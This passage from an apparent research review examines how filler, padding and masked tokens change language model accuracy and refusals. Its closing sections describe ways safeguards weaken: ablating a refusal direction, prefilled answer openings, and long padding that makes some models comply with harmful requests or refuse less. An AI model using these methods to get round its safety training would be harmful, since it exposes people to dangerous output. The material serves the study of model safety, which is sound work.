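The distance between words can change which one a model scores higher. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a query for "country" scores "France" above "chair" when the words are close, but "chair" above "France" at some greater distance. This effect, which they call semantic reversal, happens because the fast-rotating parts of the score rise and fall almost like noise as the distance grows. A second weakness, positional insensitivity, arises when the slow parts dominate and neighboring positions get nearly equal scores. Across 49 long-input test settings on two models, reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversal, and tasks that required finding one item among many were more prone to insensitivity.

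Distance alone can't explain Liu's 46-point drop. The fact was just as far from the question when the filler was visible, and the model found it almost every time. Performance fell only when a large distance was combined with no readable text in between. Liu attributes this to the absence of such gaps in training, where a word 30,000 positions back normally has thousands of readable words after it. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the effect varies between models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, masking lowered the log-probability of the right code by only 0.1 to 0.4 nats, so the code kept roughly 67% to 90% of its probability.

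Masking therefore tests a model on an unfamiliar kind of input, so a lower score under masking doesn't prove that long text does harm. Liu nevertheless confirmed Du's measurements by repeating the masked MMLU test on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, where scores fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens.

Liu also compared all the kinds of filler on MMLU, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4,096 tokens.

| Filler | Accuracy on MMLU |
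|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces, visible | 36.0% |

The 1.6-point drop with neutral text is small enough to be sampling error, since Liu's intervals for 1,000 MMLU questions reach about three points either way. The 23-point drop with spaces is too large for that. It was absent at 2,048 tokens, so it appeared somewhere between the two lengths. Spaces harmed this model the most, even though they look like the emptiest filler to a person. Du's results with spaces may therefore reflect the effect of long runs of spaces more than the effect of length.

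### How thinly attention spreads

Visible filler can also weaken the evidence by taking a share of attention from it, an effect known as attention dilution. Suppose one evidence token has an attention score of 8 and each of *n* empty tokens has a score of *s*. The softmax formula gives the evidence a weight of

$$w=\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+n\,e^{s}}$$

where *e*⁸ is about 2,981.

| Empty tokens | Score of each | Weight on the evidence |
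|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 30,000 | −2 | 0.42 |
| 30,000 | −3.4 | 0.75 |

If the empty tokens score zero, the evidence keeps three-quarters of the attention among 1,000 of them but only about a tenth among 30,000. Slightly lower scores for the empty tokens offset much of this loss. To keep the evidence's weight the same with thirty times as many empty tokens, the gap between its score and theirs must widen by ln 30, or about 3.4. A model that has learned to score filler low can therefore read a great deal of it with little loss of attention on the evidence, which fits Liu's results with neutral text. One contradictory sentence with a score of 8 would halve the weight on the evidence, as would 2,981 empty tokens with a score of zero.

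*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, dilution is unavoidable in the long run, because every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. The length at which this becomes harmful depends on how wide the limits are, so the proof doesn't give one. Real models also give much of their attention to an attention sink, so the evidence rarely has all of it even before any empty text is added.

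A smaller attention weight on the evidence does not have to change the answer, either, because the filler's value vectors may contribute nothing that later layers use. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) makes this point about a simple memory task. If the layer cancels out the values of the tokens it should ignore, the evidence's contribution shrinks but keeps its direction, and a later normalization step can restore its size.

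Liu measured the share of attention that went to the evidence in the eight attention heads (parallel attention units within the layers) that gave it the most attention. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. In inputs without a rival code, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10%. Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, so the link is a correlation. Dilution also cannot explain the losses with masked tokens, because those tokens receive no attention.

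Dilution probably matters most at extreme lengths. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document among a million tokens of documents to dilution. One remedy tested there multiplies all attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. This widens the gap between the scores of the evidence and those of everything else as the input grows, as the arithmetic above requires. The inputs were real documents, many of which may resemble the right one, so the result does not show that a million empty tokens would do the same damage.

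### Ordinary prose before a reasoning problem

Looking up a code takes no reasoning, and Liu limits the claim to retrieval. Two other 2026 studies surround reasoning problems with long, readable, irrelevant text.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, embedded whole GSM8K problems in 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia and news text. When the problem came at the end, four of five models scored within about six points of their no-filler scores at every length. The fifth, GLM-4.7-FlashX, fell from 96% to 86% at 64,000 tokens. Each condition had only 50 problems, so this drop is a difference of five answers.

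When the problem was in the middle of the empty text, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 58% at 64,000 tokens. A second sample of problems gave a similar result, and the average loss across the two was 30 points. MiMo-v2-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 were unaffected. The effect therefore depends on the combination of position, length and model, and results from a 7-billion-parameter model may not carry over to larger ones.

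Content mattered far more than length in this study too. When the surrounding text was other, unanswered math questions, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 98% with the intended problem at the end to 4% with it in the middle. Across the two kinds of math filler, 76% of the five original models' wrong answers in the middle position matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, so the models often solved a different problem from the intended one.

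GSM8K is easy for current models. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) used harder problems, consisting of 400 olympiad-level mathematics questions and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. It put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each problem and labelled the text as old data. The table compares results with and without this text. Reasoning length is the average number of tokens a model writes before its final answer to an olympiad problem.

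| Model | Olympiad accuracy | Olympiad reasoning length | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 28,771 → 16,415 | 85.1% → 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 9,240 → 6,252 | 84.1% → 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 24,180 → 11,876 | 78.3% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% → 80.3% | 23,090 → 19,879 | 89.6% → 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 29,615 → 23,380 | 81.6% → 78.0% |

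Accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons and stayed level in the tenth. This is the best evidence for Du's side of the dispute, because the added text was readable, the full problem appeared at the end, and the models were recent and mostly large. The Shakespeare text was irrelevant rather than meaningless, but the subject of the added text seems to matter little. When the team replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, the two models they tested scored within half a point of their Shakespeare results.

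The models did not appear to misread the problems. In a follow-up on easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer somewhat sooner with the plays than without them, after 698 tokens instead of 797, but then did much less checking. To isolate this drop in checking, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again after different amounts of irrelevant text. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. Words such as "but" and "alternatively" also became rarer.

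Accuracy drops most on hard problems because the model stops earlier, without checking its answer. Checking rarely changes the answer to an easy problem, so skipping it does little harm there. In repeated runs on 30 olympiad problems, most of the drop came from medium and hard problems. GSM8K problems are easier still, which may be why putting neutral prose before them lowered accuracy so little.

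Shorter checking is only part of the cause, because the checks also worked less well when the irrelevant text was present. The team took solutions that Gemma had written after the plays and inserted an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy reached 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% for the bare problem. Further training on padded examples also only partly helped a 7-billion-parameter model. With 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text, its reasoning returned to nearly normal length, but it scored 93.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 96.1% without the text.

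In other experiments that vary the filler, its effect differs greatly between tasks and models. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models had to process many items in one prompt, and adding irrelevant text to each item barely changed their success. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded a Korean spelling test with Korean prose, English translations, symbols or lists. Some models scored about the same with every filler, while others did much worse with English text.

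*Back to the Question* (2026) applied the same idea to images, replacing each distracting picture with a black one of the same size. This removes the content but keeps the number and position of the image tokens. On three benchmarks, the black images hurt performance substantially less than the real ones did. On a fourth, MIMIC, more of the drop seemed to come from length. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) studies how long padding affects refusals by AI agents.

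None of these studies compares neutral prose, spaces and a masked gap on the same hard problems in a large model. Liu's MMLU test has all three conditions, but it uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model and stops at 4,096 tokens. Rodionov and colleagues tested up to 64,000 tokens on larger models, including some with 120 billion parameters or more, but only with prose. Researchers could run the full comparison on an open model such as gpt-oss-120b, where they can set the mask and the position numbers. This would show how much of the drop in performance Du found on reasoning tasks with masked input also occurs with ordinary text, and how much comes from the gap.

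## When do filler tokens make a model better?

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, can make a model more accurate when placed between the question and the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave small systems of equations to DeepSeek V3, a large open model. It got 31% right when it answered immediately and 61% right when filler came before the answer. Most models tested in 2023 had gained nothing from filler.

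Nearly all of these experiments don't let the model write out its reasoning. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, usually helps far more than filler, so the fair comparison is between filler and an immediate answer.

### More room but no more steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the content of written reasoning matters or any extra tokens would do. They replaced the reasoning written by a 175-billion-parameter chat model with rows of "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had produced for the question. The filler did not raise accuracy on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it lowered accuracy slightly on at least two. Real reasoning had raised the same model's score on algebra word problems from 28% to 43%.

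*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler tokens. GPT-4 may have been an early exception. Filler raised its GSM8K score by about ten percentage points, but produced no clear gain on three other mathematics tasks.

Pfau and colleagues explain that filler tokens could, in principle, let a model do more calculations side by side, but the number of layers still limits how many calculations can build on one another. Every token passes through the same fixed stack of layers. At layer 5, a filler token such as a dot can use results computed at earlier tokens by layer 4, but not results computed at layer 20. Written reasoning lifts this limit because each intermediate result the model writes down enters the bottom layer as a new token, and the next calculation can start from it.

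A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. Adding filler makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so the model stays within TC⁰. A long enough chain of thought can let it solve problems outside that class.

Filler could still help with problems inside the class that need many calculations at once. Pfau and colleagues built one, called 3SUM. The model sees a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The answer is yes for 01, 10, 73 and 27, because 73 and 27 make 90, and adding 10 makes 00.

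Attention compares tokens in pairs, so checking triples directly is hard for a small transformer. Twelve strings form 220 triples but only 66 pairs. The model can use each filler dot to add one pair in one layer and look for a third string that cancels the sum in the next. At the answer token, it then only has to find a dot with a match. The dots' computations don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

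A 34-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 100% accuracy on 3SUM with twelve strings when given dots as filler. Without dots it reached 66%, close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On a related task, matching pairs in a disguised list, the scores were 93.6% with filler and 78.7% without.

The model learned to use the dots only with particular training, in which half of the examples showed the pair sums written out and the other half showed dots in their place. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on a longer version of the task stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Training also failed in eight of nine runs when the written solutions were serial, with each step depending on the one before. Pfau and colleagues concluded that ordinary language models would start to use filler only if their training text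 contained enough problems that split into parallel parts and enough solutions that showed the split.

### Which models gain

By December 2025, some models did better with filler even without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems. The prompt included ten solved examples, and the model's reply already began with "Answer:", so it could not reason in writing first. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems without filler and 51.0% when a count from 1 to 300 followed each problem (paired test, *p* = 0.0000004).

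The kind of filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5, which solved 50% of the problems with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of mock Latin. Beyond a certain point, the amount also mattered little. The model solved 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000. Repeating the problem five times also gave about 51%, although a repeated problem is not an empty input. With 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, the model solved 90.6%, so filler improved its score by about an eighth as much as written reasoning did.

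Many other models gain on some tasks but not others. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 nested arithmetic expressions and 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers. Each prompt had ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
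|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

With 1,000 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so changes of two or three points may be chance. GPT-5.5 solved over 98% of both sets without filler, so it had almost no room to improve. The largest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. Anthropic's software does not let users set the start of that model's reply, and when prompted to produce counting filler, the model wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, so the remaining problems were probably easier.

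Filler can also lower accuracy. On similar arithmetic problems, Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% when the filler was a count to 100, but rose to 68.3% when the prompt instead repeated the problem ten times. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B showed no significant change with filler.

DeepSeek V3 did better with filler tokens on tasks that Brauer and colleagues designed, in which each answer depends on a named intermediate value. They tested it alongside Kimi K2, another large open model, with five solved examples in each prompt.

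| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations, so its last row is not comparable with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's net gain on two facts was small, but many individual answers changed. A counting filler turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, so many others must have gone from right to wrong. Kimi K2.5 is a later model trained to reason in writing. With that reasoning switched off, filler raised its score on the equations from 31% to 46%.

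The largest gain is on the equations, which is surprising because each step in them depends on the one before. In one problem, the variable *bec* is 50, another variable is twice *bec* minus 21, and the question asks for twice that second variable minus 29. The model has to compute 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129. Filler doesn't let a model do more steps in sequence, but a model with about 60 layers probably has enough of them for four short operations. The extra positions may help the model find the right variables among the decoys in the prompt or repeat an error-prone step, both of which it can do in parallel.

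The contrast between parallel and serial work doesn't predict the other results well either. Multiplication splits into many independent products of digits, while nested arithmetic has to be solved from the inside out. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gained only on multiplication, as the theory suggests, but Opus 4.5 gained about equally on both.

### What happens at the filler positions

If filler helps by giving the model more computation, it should work only after the question, because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed before the question. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Opus 4.5 the repeated word "pause" as filler. On multiplication, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points with the filler after the question and by 1.6 points with it before. On nested arithmetic, accuracy rose by 6.7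 points with the filler after the question and fell by 1.6 points with it before.

In DeepSeek V3, filler tokens relay information from the question to the answer. Without filler, the position where the answer forms puts as much as 15.8% of its attention on the question. When dots are added as filler, that share drops to 3% or 4% at the same layer, while the dots receive 13% if there are ten of them and 18% if there are a hundred. The dots attend to the question and to one another.

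Brauer and colleagues then looked for the intermediate values with the logit lens, a technique that uses a hidden state from the middle of the network to score each word or number as if the model were about to write it. In the task with two facts, the first atomic number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. Nobody could see this computation in the visible text, because the dots are the same for every question.

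A number that can be read from a hidden state may play no part in the model's answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the keys and values stored at the dots from one question to another. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. If the dots carry the recalled fact, then moving silicon's dots into the Mozart question should push the answer toward 107.

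Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots each, the donor's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th, but the model gave it in only 6.4% of pairs. The transplant changed the output in 35% of the equation pairs, usually to something other than the donor's answer.

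The exact positions also mattered. In the task with two facts, Brauer and colleagues moved only the 12 positions where the logit lens most often showed the first atomic number. This produced 93% of the effect of moving the whole stretch of filler. The remaining 41 positions had little effect.

These tests show that the answer depends on what the model computes at the dots. They don't show whether that computation causes the improvement. Without filler, the model also computes intermediate values at the position where the answer forms, so filler might mainly move that work to the dots. A more direct test is to let the answer position attend to the filler but block the filler from attending to the question.

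Baherwani and colleagues ran that test on Qwen3-235B, using multiplication problems without solved examples. The model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with a count as filler, and 60.7% when the count tokens could not attend to anything before them. In a second series, the scores were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%. The gain in the third condition can't come from extra computation on the question, since the filler tokens had no access to it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that it comes from a change in how attention spreads or from an effect of position. The gains were only 3.4 to 7 points, in a model that usually benefits little from filler. Running the same test on DeepSeek V3's equations, where the gain is 30 points, would provide much stronger evidence about the extra-computation account.

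### A general shift in activations

Another explanation is that meaningless tokens change the model's internal signals in a way that happens to help, whatever the question is. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reported that six models scored higher on two mathematics tests when a long row of slashes was inserted between the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the question. Brauer and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from filler tokens placed before the question.

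In this position the slashes can affect how the model encodes the question. Shi and colleagues argue that because the slashes are identical, the values they add shift every token's attention output in nearly the same direction. In the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token's vector separately, this shift leaves fewer values close to zero and more far from it. Digits, mathematical operators and conjunctions start with the most near-zero values, so Shi and colleagues propose that the shift strengthens the tokens that matter most for reasoning.

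To support this, they left out the slashes and edited the first layer directly, moving some near-zero values away from zero by random amounts. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.4% normally, 75.0% with meaningless tokens and 73.4% with the edit. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.0%, 44.9% and 45.8%. The edit shows that such a shift could help, but similar scores don't prove that the slashes work the same way.

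The gains are small. On MATH-500, they ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 points, averaged over five runs. On AIME 2024, the largest gain was 5.2 points, or one or two of the 30 problems. The choice of token and length also matters. Shi and colleagues compared slashes with question marks by trying several lengths of each and keeping the best result, a method that favors lucky runs. Even at their best length, question marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 72.4% to 69.6%.

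The tokens' position mattered much more than their presence. In the same model, putting meaningless tokens at the very start of the input lowered the MATH-500 score to 69.6%, and putting them at a random place lowered it to 51.2%. Putting them at the end lowered it to zero, because the model kept repeating them.

Shi's results may conflict less with those of Brauer and colleagues than they appear to, because Shi's models could write out their solutions, while Brauer's had to answer immediately. A slight change in how a model encodes the question could lead it to write a different solution, which might raise the score by a point or two over several hundred problems. This cannot explain the gains from filler placed after the question, because the causal rule prevents later tokens from changing how the question is encoded. Such filler could change only how the model processes the filler itself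 and the answer.

### A change in how the model answers

Filler may also work like any other change to a prompt, by altering how the model responds. This explanation could apply to Greenblatt's result, because Greenblatt told the model in the prompt that the filler would "give you extra space to process the problem before answering". A follow-up with Opus 4.5 varied this statement and the filler separately.

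| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as distractor tokens | 51.1% |
| Filler announced but left out | 45.8% |

The wording made almost no difference, and the announcement alone did nothing. If the tokens themselves put the model into a more careful mode, they should also help when placed before the question, but they hardly helped Opus 4.5 there. Extra computation therefore remains the better explanation for this model.

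In Qwen3.5-397B, by contrast, some fillers clearly changed how the model answered. Baherwani and colleagues ran it on their own machines with 17 kinds of filler and ten solved multiplication problems in each prompt. It scored 90.6% without filler. Fibonacci numbers, dots and the digits of pi raised the score by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Lists of animals, fruits or NATO alphabet words lowered it to zero.

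The model could still multiply, but after a word list it produced long text instead of the bare number that the solved examples had taught it to give. When at least a quarter of the filler was animal names, the replies became so long that the server timed out. A test that accepts only short numerical answers counts all of this as wrong, as happened with Phi-4's unreadable JSON, so drops of this kind are weak evidence of how well the model can calculate.

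Which fillers help also depends on the solved examples in the prompt. On multiplication with Qwen3-235B, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but raised it when the prompt had five or ten, each containing the same filler. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered accuracy without examples, and all 17 raised it with ten examples, by 2.1 points on average. The pattern was weaker with 100 filler tokens. Twelve kinds helped in either case, but the effects varied about four times as much without examples. An unfamiliar string before the answer may confuse a model until examples show that an ordinary answer follows it. If so, part of the gain with examples comes from removing that confusion.

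For this reason, tests without examples are harder to interpret. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) placed spaces, newlines, tabs, periods, dashes or padding tokens just before the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions. SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest model tested, gained up to 12.4 points. With 64 spaces, its score on the ARC science test rose from 42.7% to 53.0%. Qwen2.5-32B gained at most a fraction of a point from spaces.

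Jang and colleagues conclude that filler makes up for a small model's limited capacity. Greenblatt's results suggest otherwise, since weak models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did not improve significantly at mathematics. Another possible explanation is that Jang and colleagues scored only the option letters, and a weak model may favor one letter regardless of the question. Filler that weakened this bias would raise the score without helping the model solve the problems.

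Padding tokens worked badly as filler for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which got its best results from them. More than 64 of them sharply lowered the other models' scores. Llama-3.1-8B has no padding token of its own, so Jang and colleagues used its end-of-text token, and even 256 of these left it well above its normal score. This doesn't rule out the end-of-text token as the cause of Llama 2's empty answer after eight unmasked padding tokens, because a test based only on the option letters would not reveal an empty answer.

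The benefit of spaces also ends abruptly. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU rose from 65.0% to 67.5% with 512 spaces, then fell to 64.4% with 1,024 and 32.5% with 2,048, which is not far above guessing. Jang and colleagues attribute the drop to training, since ordinary text rarely contains long runs of such tokens.

Training also affects whether filler helps. Jang and colleagues added 64 newlines to each ARC question and tested saved versions of OLMo-2-13B from different points in its training. The newlines lowered accuracy through most of the first phase, which covers general text, and gave a slight gain only late in that phase. After the model had learned to follow instructions, the newlines raised its score by about one point at every stage tested, even though its developers had not trained it to use filler.

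## Can empty text change whether a model refuses?

Empty text can make a model refuse more often or less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya and colleagues put 200,000 random tokens after harmful tasks. Refusals by GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while refusals by xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell by at least half. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so safety training may account for only part of the change.

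Research on how models form a refusal helps explain why text outside the request can affect whether they refuse. Most of this research uses ordinary requests with nothing added, so applying it to empty text is an inference.

### How a text model forms a refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, averaged a model's hidden states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

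$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad h'=h-(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

The vector *r* is the refusal direction, and *r̂* is the same vector scaled to length one. The second formula removes the part of a hidden state *h* that points along *r̂*. This edit sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. However, *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs* reports that some small models have no single well-defined refusal direction.

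If a model has a refusal direction, an empty input can change whether it refuses by shifting the hidden state along that direction, even if the model's representation of the request's topic stays the same.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The team looked at requests the models had handled wrongly and checked which other requests had similar hidden states.

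| Request | Most similar at the request's last token | Most similar at the chat template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful requests | Requests the model answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless requests | Requests the model refused |

The models therefore often refused requests that they represented internally as harmless. To test the two directions further, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". This shows that the directions differ, but "No" is itself a refusal-like word. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may trigger refusal words more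 than a general concept of refusal.

The effect of empty text depends on where it is placed. Under the causal rule, text added after a request can't change the harmfulness signal at the request's last token, only the later refusal signal. Text placed before the request can change both. A detector that reads harmfulness at the end of the request should therefore be unaffected by empty text that follows it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal, but tested it on disguised requests rather than padded ones. On harmful requests that used persuasive arguments, it was right 75% of the time in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

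### The template and the first words of the answer

Zhao's team began looking at these positions after noticing that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the request. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested the template's role in six open models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length, then replaced some of the attention values computed for the harmful request with those from its partner. Replacing the values at the template tokens moved the models toward compliance much more than replacing those at the request itself.

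The template's tokens are the same for every request, so their hidden states differ between requests only because they draw on earlier text. Empty text at the end of a user's turn sits between the request and these tokens (only five in Llama 3), so they draw on both. If the empty text takes attention from the request or shifts the template's hidden states, it may change whether the model refuses.

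Refusal also depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the answers of the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also compared the trained and base models token by token and found that safety training had changed the probabilities mostly at the start of an answer. When given the first several words of a harmful answer, the trained models continued it more than half the time.

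A small change in the scores of the opening words can decide the whole answer, especially for a borderline request. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 60% of the time and with a helpful answer 40% of the time. If an empty input shifts the difference between their scores by 1 in favor of helping, the refusal probability drops to 36%. For a request that the model refuses 99.9% of the time, the same shift lowers it only to 99.7%.

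Fixed openings also contribute to over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on standard refusal statements with models trained only on explanations of why a request is unsafe. The models trained on explanations wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. Varying the opening helped, but not as much as leaving it out. Even a fixed opening with no safety language led to more false refusals, which suggests that repetition in the training answers is part of the problem. A model that links a standard opening to superficial cues in a prompt may also be more sensitive to other superficial changes, including empty text, but the study did not test this.

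Lin and colleagues (2024) found that adding a single character changed refusals in several open models from 2023 and 2024. In the test by Himelstein and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with most harmful requests when 128 unmasked padding tokens came before the request. Because the tokens came first, they could have weakened the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both.

### Harmful tasks with 200,000 tokens of padding

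Hadeliya and colleagues tested much longer additions on AI agents, which are models that use tools over several steps to carry out tasks. Their tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools such as a search engine and a social media account. One task is to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. The public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, each in four versions. The team used the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to use, so that failures would be more likely to come from the padding than from the task's difficulty.

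They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, either before the task or after it. The padding was one of four kinds:

- random tokens from a model's vocabulary
- fiction unrelated to the task
- Wikipedia and textbook passages on related subjects
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

Only the random tokens are meaningless. The fiction is irrelevant but readable, and the other two kinds could affect how a model interprets the task. The table shows results with random tokens placed after the task.

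| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% → nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | 80% → 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% → 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Slightly lower up to 50,000 tokens, then a jump near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Very high at every length | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

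Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about how far the model's refusal rate drops. The rate falls to about 10% according to the abstract, but according to the results section it is "half as high", which would be about 40%.

The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is too large to be sampling error. The model refused about 2 of the 44 tasks without padding and 17 or 18 with it, and the team ran each condition at least three times. Its refusals then fell at 800,000 tokens, even though it kept getting worse at completing tasks.

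The paper compares scores on harmful tasks across the four kinds of padding, but it does not compare refusal rates. A low score can mean that the agent refused or that it tried and failed. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. Scores fell more slowly when random tokens came before the task than after it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty connecting their actions to instructions given much earlier.

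### Refusal or general breakdown?

At these lengths, a change in refusals is hard to separate from a general loss of ability. If GPT-4.1-nano had only started refusing more, attempting 60% of harmful tasks instead of 95%, its score on them would have fallen to about 63% of its former value. It actually fell to about a third. The model's score on harmless tasks also halved, and half of 63% is roughly a third, so extra refusals and a general decline could together account for the result, though neither does alone.

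The drop in Grok 4 Fast's refusals needs even more caution. The model completed no harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so fewer refusals did not mean that it had become able to complete harmful ones. A confused answer that neither refuses nor completes the task also lowers the refusal rate.

An agent may also refuse too late, after it has already done part of the task, such as searching for dangerous information. Some agents used at least one tool before refusing, and longer padding increased the proportion of these delayed refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

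Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that safety training caused all the added refusals. It may have contributed, since GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose sooner for financial fraud and illegal activities than for other categories. But the 44 tasks were split into eight categories, so each had only five or six tasks. A language model also classified the answers, and it may have counted some as refusals when the agent said it could not proceed because it had lost track of the task.

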